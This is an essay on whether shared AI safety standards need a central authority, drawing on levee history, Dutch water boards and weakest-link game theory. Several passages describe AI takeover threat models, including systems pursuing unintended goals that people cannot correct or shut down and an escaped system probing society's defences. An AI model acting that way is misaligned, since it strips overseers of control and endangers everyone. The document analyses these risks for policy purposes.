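# Does a shared AI safety standard need a central authority? The levee argument tested

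## The claim that a long levee needs one strong authority

A levee is a raised bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river or the sea off low land. British and Dutch writers usually call it a dike. The people of the Indus valley built levees from about 2600 BC, and ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia and China all had them. The modern levees of the Mississippi total more than 5,600 kilometres, and one runs about 610 kilometres south from Pine Bluff, Arkansas. A long levee usually crosses the land of many communities, and often many of them helped build it, because the work is too much for any one village.

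A long levee creates a problem of government because if one community builds its stretch too low, or packs the earth carelessly, the river floods the neighbours too, however good their own stretches are. Some scholars have concluded that a long levee needs a strong governing authority to hold every stretch to the same standard, and that early governments may have grown out of this need. A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence, where several companies are meant to share safety standards. Do they need a central authority, meaning one body with power over all of them, or can they keep to a common standard without one?

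### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the levee argument has three steps:

1. A levee fails at its weakest point.
2. Its height and workmanship must therefore be even along its whole length.
3. One strong authority must therefore direct the work.

As a matter of basic hydraulics, a levee fails at its weakest point. Water can run over a low stretch, wear away the face of the bank, or soak into the earth until it gives way. The most dangerous result is a breach, a gap through which the river pours onto the land behind, and one breach is enough to cause a flood. If a ten-kilometre levee is six metres high for nine kilometres and four metres high for the tenth, it can hold back only a four-metre flood, and the extra two metres of earth along the other nine kilometres add no protection.

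The demand for evenness follows from this, and it means that every stretch of the levee must hold the same flood. A bank on sand may have to be broader than a bank on clay to do so. Engineers can make evenness less important by dividing the land behind the levee with cross-banks, so that a breach floods only one compartment. Evenness along one bank does not protect people on the other side of the river. A levee confines the flow and makes the water higher and faster, which can make flooding worse for them.

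The step to a single authority is different in kind because it is a claim about people, and it doesn't follow from facts about water. Suppose ten villages share a levee. They could agree on a height, mark it on a post at every boundary, and inspect the bank together each autumn. If one village let its stretch sink, the other nine would complain, since they would expect to flood too, and they might do the repair themselves and send the bill. Nobody would have power over all ten. The arrangement could easily collapse. One village may be too poor to do its share, another may stand on higher ground and care less, and if enough of them doubt that the rest will build, none has much reason to start (the formal weakest-link model makes this last difficulty precise). Finding out whether ten villages can manage it would require evidence about how villages behave.

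So the argument depends on an unstated premise that separate builders cannot agree on a standard, check one another and deal with those who fall short. This may be true in some valleys but not in others.

People run together two claims when they say a levee "needs" a central authority. The first is that central authority is necessary, so that no long levee will be even without it. A single long, even levee run by several independent bodies would refute this, which makes the Dutch dikes, with their local boards, an important case. The second is that central authority is sufficient, so that any levee with one body in charge will be even. A single uneven levee under one designer would refute this, and New Orleans in 2005 is the obvious case to examine. Someone can hold either claim and reject the other. Most practical proposals need only a milder claim, that a central authority makes evenness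 more likely. No single case can refute that claim, and supporting it takes a number of cases.

An authority can also make a levee even without making it high enough. If it holds every stretch to the same poor standard, the people behind the levee still get flooded.

### Wittfogel and the hydraulic state

The best-known attempt to connect waterworks with strong government is *Oriental Despotism* (Wittfogel, 1957). Karl Wittfogel, a German historian of China, argued that the need to control large bodies of water had helped to produce the centralised, all-powerful states of Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and elsewhere.

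He started from the physical behaviour of water. A farmer can work the soil or tend a crop alone or with a few helpers, but large amounts of water run to the lowest point and gather there, and handling them is a task that "is solved either by mass labor or not at all". A family or a few neighbours could look after small ditches and dams. He called this small-scale irrigation hydroagriculture, to distinguish it from the large, government-run kind, which he called hydraulic.

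Mass labour needs leaders to check a register for how many men each place can spare, call them up, get them to the site, divide them into diggers and carriers, and make sure they are fed. In nineteenth-century Egypt, the ruler Mehmed Ali put the whole conscriptable population to work on his canals in four shifts of 45 days each. An organisation like that reaches most of the country, and Wittfogel wrote that those who control it are "uniquely prepared to wield supreme political power".

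Flood control was as much a part of this as irrigation. He called irrigation works preparatory and embankments protective, and in some regions the embankments were a much bigger job. Around 1900, Bengal had 97 miles of larger irrigation canals and 1,298 miles of embankments. On the plains of North China, the most fertile land was also the most exposed to floods, and the embankments were as large as the irrigation works or larger. Chinese tradition also links water and political power in the legend of the Great Yü, who rose from chief water official to king and founded the first hereditary dynasty.

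People who make the levee argument often have Wittfogel in mind, but his reasoning does not support it. He argues that flood control leads to political leadership because the digging takes many men, and they need a commander. His argument does not consider whether one stretch of embankment is as high as the next. Organising labour and matching heights are separate problems. Ten villages that each build their own stretch need no conscript army but still have to match heights, while a king with ten thousand conscripts can build a bank that is strong near the capital and weak a day's ride away.

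Wittfogel wrote that large waterworks offered despotism "the opportunity, not the necessity", and he gave exceptions. The Po plain, Venice and the Netherlands all had large waterworks, but none developed what he called a hydraulic system of government and property. He attributed this to the wider societies around them, which were already organized differently. It is a little awkward for the levee argument that the book most closely associated with it lists the Netherlands, one of the most famous diked countries in the world, as an exception.

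Later critics disputed the order of events. In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro objected that full states had arisen in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico well before large-scale irrigation. For Mesopotamia he relied on the archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams, who saw nothing to connect the rise of the southern dynasties with running a major canal system. For China he relied on the historian Jacques Gernet, who thought that the influence had run mainly from the state to irrigation, because existing states had armies that could supply the large, well-trained workforces that made the great projects possible. Carneiro granted that large waterworks, once built, added to the power of the state, but he rejected the idea that they had created the state.

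If Gernet was right, a central authority and great waterworks can appear together simply because a strong state is able to build them. The fact that empires had long embankments is therefore weak evidence that such embankments require an empire.

### Egypt: who ran the banks along the Nile

Egypt should be Wittfogel's best case because it had one river, desert on both sides and one of the world's earliest centralised states. A common reply is that Egyptians were already building large canals and levees when government was far less centralised, before the time of King Scorpion, one of the last rulers before the unification of Upper and Lower Egypt in about 3050 BC.

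*Early Hydraulic Civilization in Egypt* (Butzer 1976), which draws on the physical geography, archaeology and written records of the Nile valley, supports only part of this reply. Each summer the Nile spilled over its banks and dropped sediment beside the channel, building natural levees one to three metres above the lowest ground nearby. These levees, together with those of abandoned channels, divided the valley floor into basins. In an ordinary year the flood filled the southern basins from mid-August and reached the northernmost four to six weeks later. The water stood about a metre and a half deep for some weeks and then drained away, and farmers sowed in the wet soil. They farmed this way for almost two thousand years before unification without needing artificial works.

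Improving on nature took fairly little labour at first. People could deepen an overflow channel, cut a ditch through a low point in a natural levee, or block a drainage stream with an earth dam to keep the water in longer. The oldest evidence of such artificial irrigation that Butzer could point to, and the earliest known picture of it, is a carved ceremonial mace-head of about 3100 BC that shows King Scorpion opening a ditch with a hoe. From the network of channels and fields in the carving, he inferred that regulated irrigation was already in place by the end of the period before unification. This evidence is only slightly older than the unified state, and citing Butzer for large works older than King Scorpion overstates his claim.

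Butzer's stronger evidence concerns who managed the water afterwards. By the First Dynasty the Egyptians had sluice gates, banks along the river and cross-banks between basins, and a king ruled the whole valley. Yet Butzer found no sign of a central bureaucracy for irrigation among the many official titles that survive from the Old Kingdom, the age of the pyramids. The Egyptians also left no written water regulations, though they repeatedly wrote down other parts of their law. He concluded that the people of each basin ran their own works, with every able-bodied villager taking part, and that irrigation had no direct causal link to the political structure of the Pharaohs' state.

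Much of this argument relies on the absence of titles and laws from the records, which doesn't prove that there were no officials. Some regional administrators in Lower Egypt did hold the title "he who cuts the canals". Butzer himself called many of his suggestions deliberately speculative. He also thought that scale mattered, and the history of the big basins on the west bank of the middle valley is roughly what a believer in central authority would expect. Those basins required advanced skills, a great deal of labour and more social organisation than the small southern ones, and they stayed thinly settled until the Greek-speaking Ptolemies ruled Egypt, more than two thousand years after unification.

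Still, the Egyptian record is evidence against the idea that works of this kind always need a central manager, since Egypt had a powerful king for centuries and people seem to have managed the basins without him. It is weaker evidence against the levee argument itself. Butzer observed that nothing people did in one basin deprived the next basin downstream of its own access to the Nile, so cooperation was essential only within each basin. The levee argument, by contrast, is about one long levee on which everybody depends.

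### Iraq: a river moves and states appear

Southern Iraq offers something closer to an experiment. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) uses evidence from the region to test two kinds of theory against each other. On the cooperative view, people accept a government because it solves problems they cannot solve separately, such as building a canal across the land of several communities. On the extractive view, an elite sets up a government to collect taxes, and so chooses a place where there is something worth taxing.

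The rivers of southern Iraq ran above the surrounding plain, between natural levees of their own sediment. When heavy rain fell far upstream in Turkey and Syria, the surge could break through a levee, and the river would find a new bed below the break. In about 2850 BC this happened on a large scale. Farmers along the abandoned stretches lost their water, in a region too dry to farm without irrigation. They could leave, turn to herding, or dig long canals. On the theory that governments form to coordinate, they should appear where the river has gone and a shared canal has become worth having. On the theory that they form to extract, they should appear where the river still runs and there is a harvest to take.

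The fullest account of the design is in an earlier draft, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2022). The researchers divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres on a side, and followed them through five archaeological periods between 3900 and 2700 BC. For every square and period they recorded whether it belonged to a state and whether a canal ran within five kilometres. They then compared the change in squares that the river had moved away from with the change in squares whose access to water stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It removes fixed differences between places and trends that all places share, but it assumes that the two groups would have developed in parallel if the river had not moved. In the earlier periods the groups showed no sign of diverging.

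Allen and colleagues report that squares that lost the river became 14 percentage points more likely to belong to a state, where the average across the whole sample was 6 per cent. Comparing the effect with that average makes it look somewhat larger than it should, since the average in the draft's data had risen to 24 per cent by the last period, but 14 points is large compared with either average. The whole effect came from communities forming new states rather than old states spreading into the countryside. The chance of having a canal rose by 12 points, and the chance that the nearest city had a defensive wall rose by 11. Records of tribute, the payments in kind that early governments collected, became twice as likely. These results fit the cooperative theory better than the extractive one.

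The effect appeared only where the population had been dense before the river moved and the terrain made cooperation worthwhile. Elsewhere, people seem to have preferred moving away to being governed, so even in this case the need for shared works did not always produce a government.

The researchers described their reconstruction of state borders around 2850 BC as the more speculative part of the data. They therefore ran the test again using only the presence of administrative buildings in the nearest city, and found a similarly large effect. The whole comparison still rests on one movement of one river system. Much of the data comes from surveys by Adams, the archaeologist who had seen no connection between canals and the rise of dynasties in this region.

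The study concerns irrigation canals. The levees in it are natural ridges whose failure starts the events it describes, and nobody builds one to a standard. A canal is like a levee in some ways, because one blocked section cuts off water to everyone downstream. But the data don't measure how evenly people dug or maintained the canals. The study is still the best ancient evidence for a weaker form of the necessity claim, that when a work has to cross several communities, they may need some body above them to get it built.

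That body was not especially strong. Before the river moved, people lived in large kinship groups, or lineages, which settled their own disputes and maintained their own ditches. The new governments worked like larger lineages, mainly coordinating between groups and settling quarrels. The ruler, the *lugal*, had no enforceable authority over individuals. He worked through the heads of the lineages, and the lineages supplied the labour. Allen and colleagues examined the text of 5,885 clay tablets and found that lineage leaders appeared more often in government records after states had formed, which suggests that the new rulers relied on them.

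### Four tasks, and the AI counterpart

"One strong authority" is too blunt a phrase for this evidence. The lugal coordinated the work but did not dig, and the Pharaoh ruled the valley but seems to have left the basins alone. It is clearer to ask who did each of four tasks: writing the standard (for a levee, how high and broad the bank must be), inspecting the work, punishing those who fall short, and supplying the money or labour. Wittfogel's conscripts supplied labour. A central authority may do all four tasks or just one, and independent bodies can divide them in many ways. The ancient record almost never shows whether one stretch of levee was as good as the next. Evidence of that has to come from later cases, in which people measured the banks and recorded who was to blame.

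In AI the builders are the frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models of their time. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly among them, and the group changes as other companies catch up or fall behind. A frontier developer may publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework typically lists the dangers it covers, such as a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It also describes which test results would be alarming and what the company will do if it gets them, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back. When each company writes its own framework, two companies can both be sincere and still set different standards.

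A shared standard would require the same degree of protection against the same danger, whoever trained the model. Tests and safeguards need not be identical, just as levee banks on sand and clay can differ, but somebody has to do the four tasks. Somebody must decide which results count as dangerous, and an outside auditor must check the company's conduct against the standard. A company that falls short must lose something it cares about, whether customers, money or permission to operate. Somebody must also bear the expense of testing and the loss from delay, which may be the larger of the two if a rival does not wait. A single government agency could in principle do all of this, as could some mixture of companies, auditors and several governments. The comparison with levees also assumes that one careless developer can undo the precautions of all the others, which is more plausible for some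 AI risks than for others.

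## The weakest-link model, and how far AI safety fits it

In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island called Anarchia, which lies low in the sea and has no government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land, like a slice of cake, and builds a dike along its outer edge. The island is flat, so water that comes over any one dike floods everybody. If g_i is the height that owner i builds, and G is the height of sea that the island can withstand, then

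G = min(g_i),

which means that G equals the smallest of the individual heights, as with the low stretch of a levee. Economists call a shared benefit of this kind a weakest-link good.

Most shared benefits don't depend on the smallest contribution. If ten neighbours pay into a fund for street lamps, the number of lamps depends on the total they pay. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best one, so the result depends almost entirely on the largest effort. Economists call the vaccine a best-shot good.

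In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian works out which party determines the outcome under each rule, assuming that each party weighs its own benefit against its own cost. When efforts add up, or when only the best effort counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free ride, benefiting without contributing. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio determines the outcome, because nobody gains by building higher than that party will.

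Free riding on Anarchia is therefore self-defeating, since an owner who leaves the work to the neighbours floods along with them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules on people who moved in turn. As the theory predicts, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under best-shot.

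However, the weakest-link rule works badly when owners differ. The best height for the whole island depends on the average cost of building, but the height the owners actually get depends on the highest cost. Varian showed that adding people makes this worse. Although a larger group is more likely to include somebody keen, which helps when efforts add up, it is also more likely to include somebody for whom building is very expensive. So it can make sense for the other owners to help pay for the dike of whoever has the highest building cost.

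### Why willing builders may not build

Even identical owners who all want the dike can fail to build it. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a small game from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Two owners decide separately whether to build. If both build, each gets a benefit worth 2. Building costs 1, whatever the other owner does. After subtracting the cost, one owner's results are:

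| | The other builds | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 | −1 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

Each owner does better by building if the other builds, but wastes 1 by building if the other doesn't. So there are two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither owner can do better by changing course alone. Either both build or neither does. Both owners prefer the outcome in which both build, and the textbook suggests that sensible players would reach it. But an owner who doubts that the other will build has good reason not to build either. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would do its part if it were confident that the others would do theirs.

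How confident must an owner be? Let p be the chance that the other one builds. Building then brings 2p − 1 on average and staying at home brings 0, so building pays only if p is at least 1/2. That is not very demanding. With n owners, though, p becomes the chance that all the others build. If each of them builds with probability q, independently of the rest, the condition is

q^(n−1) ≥ 1/2.

With six owners, each of the other five must be about 87 per cent likely to build before the sixth would be wise to start. With twelve, each of the other eleven must be about 94 per cent likely to build. If each is only 90 per cent likely, the chance that all eleven build is 31 per cent, and the twelfth would be unwise to start.

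The owners can escape this trap if they can see what the others are doing. Varian found that when two parties move in turn and the second can see what the first did, the only stable outcome is the best one. Owners can also escape by making binding promises. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) covers players who can commit to a rule instead of a fixed contribution. The rule that stands out in weakest-link games is to match the lowest contribution among the others, which keeps an owner from building a dike to a height that adds no protection.

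The quality of the information matters too. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a weakest-link game in which each party knows only its own costs. Almost every party then builds lower than it would like, in case another has higher costs, and the result is usually lower than even the highest-cost party would have chosen. The parties can solve this by telling each other their exact costs beforehand, and they have no reason to lie. Saying only whether their costs are likely to be high or low doesn't work, because they won't do so honestly.

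All of this assumes that nobody profits from a neighbour's effort. Suppose the two owners sell grain in the same market, and an owner who skips the dike while the other builds takes customers worth an extra 1.5. If the other builds, skipping now brings 1.5 and building brings 1. If the other skips, skipping brings 0 and building brings −1. Whatever the other does, each owner does better by skipping, so both skip and get 0, although both would get 1 if both built. The assurance problem has become a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence that the other will build no longer helps, because skipping is still the better choice.

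With a smaller temptation, such as an extra gain of 0.5, it is still stable for both owners to build, but each must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will build, up from half. If the extra gain exceeds 1, an owner does better by not building even when certain that the other will.

Fining owners who skip building can undo the change. With the gain at 1.5, a fine above 0.5 restores the assurance problem, and a fine above 1 makes building the better choice whatever the other owner does. Varian considered a legal version, in which a court sets a standard of due care and anyone who falls short of it pays for the other's losses when the system fails. Meeting the standard is then stable for both, and each knows what level of care to expect from the other. Making people pay for every failure, however careful they were, does not work in general under the weakest-link rule.

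### A ring round one's own land

Brooks accepted the model's arithmetic but disputed the island example, pointing out that nothing on Anarchia stops an owner from building a dike all the way around his own land.

He imagined a square island split down the middle between owner A in the west and owner B in the east. Each owner's coastline is as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is one side long. A can therefore enclose his half with three sides' worth of dike and stay dry even if B builds nothing. If B then wants protection, he needs only two sides' worth along his coast, because A's dike already covers the boundary. Together they build five sides' worth of dike, while a single dike around the whole island would take four.

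So the lowest stretch need not limit everyone's protection. A might have three metres of protection and B one. Cooperation is still worthwhile on this island, but partly because it saves building a wall, which is not the textbook reason. Brooks also considered an owner B who values protection too little to pay even for his own coast. In the standard model A then gives up as well, since the sea would come in from B's side. On the square island A rings his own land and B goes unprotected, and Brooks showed that the two can be better off in total this way than with a shared dike that B hardly wants.

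The objection is a good one, but its force depends on the number of owners. On a round island divided into six equal wedges, an owner enclosing his own wedge would need about 2.9 times as much dike as he would for his coast alone. With twelve wedges, he would need about 4.8 times as much. As the number of owners grows, enclosing a wedge therefore becomes more expensive relative to diking only its coast, while relying on everyone else also becomes harder.

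Brooks doubted other standard examples too. Textbooks cite the Atlantic convoys of the Second World War, which supposedly had to sail at the speed of the slowest ship. In practice a convoy left behind a ship with engine trouble, and the liner *Queen Mary* crossed most of the ocean alone, relying on its speed to avoid submarines.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, likewise thought that strict weakest-link goods were uncommon among international problems. They preferred to speak of weaker-link goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still do some good. This can bring back free riding, because a single contribution is useful by itself. In one of their examples, a contribution costs 2, and each of two countries gets a benefit of 3 if one contributes and 4 if both do. A country that contributes alone nets 1, while the other gets 3 for nothing.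 If both contribute, each nets 2, so each would rather leave it to the other.

### What people do in the laboratory

The theory has two stable outcomes but cannot predict which one people will reach. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment on this question. In each of several rounds, players who could not talk to each other chose a number from 1 to 7, representing effort. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but each player paid more for choosing a higher number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 that round. A player who chose 1 was sure of $0.70, while a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

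Under these payments, a player deciding between 7 and 1 will find 7 worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the game with two owners. In a group of fifteen, each of the others would have to be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

The results were stark. Of 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached the best outcome. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected these results with those of later studies and compared where groups stood in the fifth round:

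| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Trust seems to break down somewhere between two and six players, which is a little worrying if about six companies have to cooperate. The players in these experiments had far less information than companies do, but communication doesn't always solve the problem. In other experiments, it helped small groups and had mixed results in larger ones.

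Weber found that large groups could do better if they started small. He began with pairs, which almost always reached 7, and gradually added players until each group had twelve. When newcomers could see the group's record, three of the nine groups still had a lowest choice of 7 at full size, three had fallen to 1, and three were in between. When newcomers could not see the record, all three groups fell to 1, as did all five groups that started with twelve. A good record therefore helps sustain high effort, but only if newcomers know about it.

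The most encouraging results come from letting players choose their partners. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011), groups of 8 and 24 played the same kind of game for 30 rounds. Some groups had to play together as before. In others, players also chose their partners each round, and two players became partners only if both agreed. Each player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their partners and rose with the number of partners, so dropping a partner reduced earnings if the lowest effort stayed the same.

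In the groups of 8, the lowest effort averaged 2.9 when players had fixed partners and 6.3 when they could choose their partners. In the groups of 24, it averaged 1 and 5.4. There were only three large groups of each type, but the gap is very large. By the later rounds, nearly everyone who could choose partners was picking an effort of 7 and playing with everyone else in the group.

They reached this result by excluding players who made less effort. In the groups of 8, when a player made less effort than a partner, and the least of all that partner's contacts, the partner dropped that player in the next round 39 per cent of the time. When a player made at least as much effort as the partner, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. About seven in ten of the excluded players who had made the least effort then raised it, and most of them kept offering to deal with the partner who had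 dropped them. Slightly more than half of the exclusions cost the excluding player money in the short run.

No central authority ran these groups, but the experimenters showed everyone's past choices to everyone else, which amounts to free and perfect inspection. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that choosing partners raised effort even when exclusion did not materially hurt the person excluded, so simply getting away from careless partners seems to have been valuable.

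### Which AI harms have a weakest link

AI can do harm in many ways, and the importance of the least careful developer varies a great deal between them.

The AI risk that most closely matches Anarchia is deliberate misuse on a catastrophic scale. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try one model after another and use whichever is least well guarded. Barbieri and Malueg illustrate their weakest-link game with a very similar case, in which two countries try to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy who will go to the least protected source. If one company releases a capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards at its competitors give little protection against that person. The weakest link is the least careful developer among those whose models could do the damage, so a badly guarded model that is too weak to help with the weapon doesn't matter here.

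Loss of control fits the weakest-link model less closely. The fear is that a developer will build a system that pursues goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct or shut down. One such failure could be a disaster for everyone, including the customers and staff of more careful companies. But the risks from different developers also accumulate. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 27 per cent. If two of them cut their own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 12 per cent. Those two have more than halved the danger, which could not happen under a strict weakest-link rule. But they cannot bring it below 10 per cent by making their own systems safer while the third developer's risk stays the same.

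AI safety differs from a levee in its timing. A flood tests every stretch of a levee at once, and only the lowest stretch matters. AI accidents can happen separately, and each developer adds its own chance of one.

Recent economic models of AI competition differ on how each company adds to the shared danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds up the hazards from all the companies, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger depends on how far the most advanced company has moved ahead of what safety research can handle, so only the leader counts. This is also a weakest-link rule if each company's contribution is restraint, because the company that holds back least sets the danger for both companies.

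Many everyday harms add up across companies. If people use AI models to write fraudulent emails, the damage depends roughly on how many emails each model produces and how convincing they are. A careful company with hundreds of millions of users therefore prevents far more damage than a careless company with few users adds. For these harms, good standards at the largest companies matter more than uniform standards across all companies.

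Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it. But everybody may then wait for somebody else to do the work. A common rule requiring equal research from every company would be a poor remedy, since only one good result is needed. Companies still have to apply that result, and at that point the least careful one can matter again.

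Society can also build its own defences, which are a counterpart to Brooks's ring. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, software firms can repair flaws before attackers use them, and hospitals can stock protective equipment. These defences help whichever model an attacker uses, so the outcome depends less on the least careful developer.

The AI case differs from the square island in two important ways. Brooks's owner decides for himself whether a ring is worth its price, whereas hospitals, software firms and taxpayers pay much of the cost of society's defences and have little say in what AI developers do. A ring also suits some dangers much better than others. Screening DNA orders is a definite task for a small number of firms. It is harder to know what kind of ring would protect people from a system that had escaped its developers' control, because such a system,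 unlike the sea, might search for gaps in the defences.

The results on choosing partners carry over only in part, for a similar reason. Players in the laboratory who dropped a careless partner were immediately unaffected by that partner's low effort. AI developers can refuse to share research with a careless rival, and customers and chip suppliers can refuse to deal with it. This exclusion can punish the rival, and may cost it a lot of money, but everyone remains exposed to its models.

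### Which game developers are playing

If safety work didn't put frontier developers at a competitive disadvantage, they would face something like the first game with two owners, and each would mainly need confidence that the others would do their part. Competition adds an extra gain from skipping that work, because a company that spends three months on further tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Much depends on the size of that gain.

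In Gan's model, competition between AI companies greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent.

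This is because a company demands a larger safety gain in return for a delay when it acts alone. Acting together, the three would accept another month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard (which differs slightly from probability) by 0.25 percentage points. A company acting alone requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Some of the difference arises because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, but most comes from the contest for the prize. A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold, because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which each would gain by speeding up again.

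Gan presents these figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that real competition is this strong. The common rule also brings capability research close to a halt, leaving it 0.06 per cent of computing power. If the rule can add no more than a year's delay, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 per cent.

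When Gan made every company in his model raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 per cent. The companies offset part of the benefit by racing faster. A shared standard for safety work that does not limit speed can therefore do some good in this model, but less than it would if the companies kept to their old pace. Gan criticises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, for the same reason, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

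Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful under some conditions. They model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and can see and respond to each other's progress. A disaster would end the profits of both. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, companies that are level with each other pause once they reach the limit of what safety research can handle, then advance only as fast as that research does. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, and the companies face an assurance problem because each will hold back if it expects the other to. Faster progress in safety research and more patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

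The two papers differ partly because Gan's companies each choose one pace and keep to it, so none can respond to a rival that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that surges ahead can expect its rivals to respond. But pacing becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide their most capable systems for a while before releasing them, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. In both models, companies care about catastrophe only because it would end their profits. People who run real companies presumably also want to stay alive, which should make restraint somewhat easier.

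In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

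The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk would explain who played unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. Instead, players were more likely to choose unsafely if their opponent had done so in the round before. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this finding was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. They looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need repeating. The risk in this game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. Still, one would expect players to copy a rival's carelessness in an assurance problem that is going wrong.

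A race can also favor careless developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to build AI that far surpasses humans. The least careful developer would then also be the most advanced, which is the worst combination in a model where the leader determines the level of danger.

None of this settles which game frontier developers are in, and they may not all be in the same one, given the measured differences in how they keep their voluntary commitments. A company with a comfortable lead and a valuable reputation may need only to know that its rivals are testing properly, so a clear written standard and inspectors everyone trusts could be enough. A company that is running out of money and a few months behind may gain so much by skipping the tests that it would do so even if it were certain that everyone else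 was complying. Inspectors could catch it, but someone would also have to impose a penalty large enough to outweigh that company's gain.

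## Dutch dikes: local boards, shared rules and inspection

For most of their history, the Dutch held back the sea and the rivers without a national water authority. About a quarter of the country lies at or below sea level, and roughly two-thirds of it could flood. The state set up a national water agency only in 1798, more than six centuries after local water boards began their work. A water board (*waterschap*) is a public body that manages water in one area, with its own powers to make rules, levy taxes and punish.

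People on the northern coast first lived on artificial mounds. They switched to dikes in the tenth century, according to Batavialand, a Dutch heritage museum. The early dikes were modest banks that farmers built with spades and hand-barrows. The legal historian van der Linden (1988) writes in *De Nederlandse waterhuishouding en waterstaatsorganisatie tot aan de moderne tijd* that a continuous line of dikes protected all of the low Netherlands by about 1350. He thought that local communities had started the work and that their lords intervened only occasionally before the thirteenth century.

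Around 1122, some twenty farming communities dammed a branch of the Rhine near Wijk bij Duurstede, south-east of Utrecht, so that they could farm the wilderness downstream. Each community was responsible for maintaining a share of the dam, and together they formed one of the first local boards, with the legal power to enforce that duty.

### How a board kept its dike in repair

A board first divided the upkeep of the dike among the landowners, roughly in proportion to their land. Sometimes it assigned a stretch to a village, which divided it among the farms. A drawing from 1789 shows numbered posts along the river dike at Ochten, marking where each person's stretch began and ended. The duty went with the land. *Juridische verkaveling van publieke taken*, which covers dike upkeep in the peat districts from the eleventh to the thirteenth century, calls this a double allotment, because a farmer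 who received the right to use a piece of land also received a share of the common work.

The board then inspected the dike on set rounds. Its chairman, the dike reeve, asked the other members traditional questions, and they judged whether each stretch was in order. Boards still make these rounds. In *Dijkschouw start vanaf 7 april* (2026), the water board Hoogheemraadschap De Stichtse Rijnlanden announced a spring inspection of the Lek dike south of Utrecht to check whether residents and landowners had repaired the grass and reseeded bare patches after the high-water season. Before the autumn 2025 round, the board had told them to level molehills and footpaths and warned that it would act immediately against violations (De Stichtse Rijnlanden, 2025).

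If a stretch failed the inspection, its owner had to repair it and pay a penalty. A charter of 1284 from the Vianen area let the inspectors stay at the nearest inn and eat and drink at the owner's expense until the work was good enough, so waiting only increased the bill. The same charter fined a whole district five shillings if it neglected its duty. If an owner did nothing, the board could have the work done and recover the cost from the land. Rijnland, the board around Leiden, was already using this power in 1226, when people described it as local custom.

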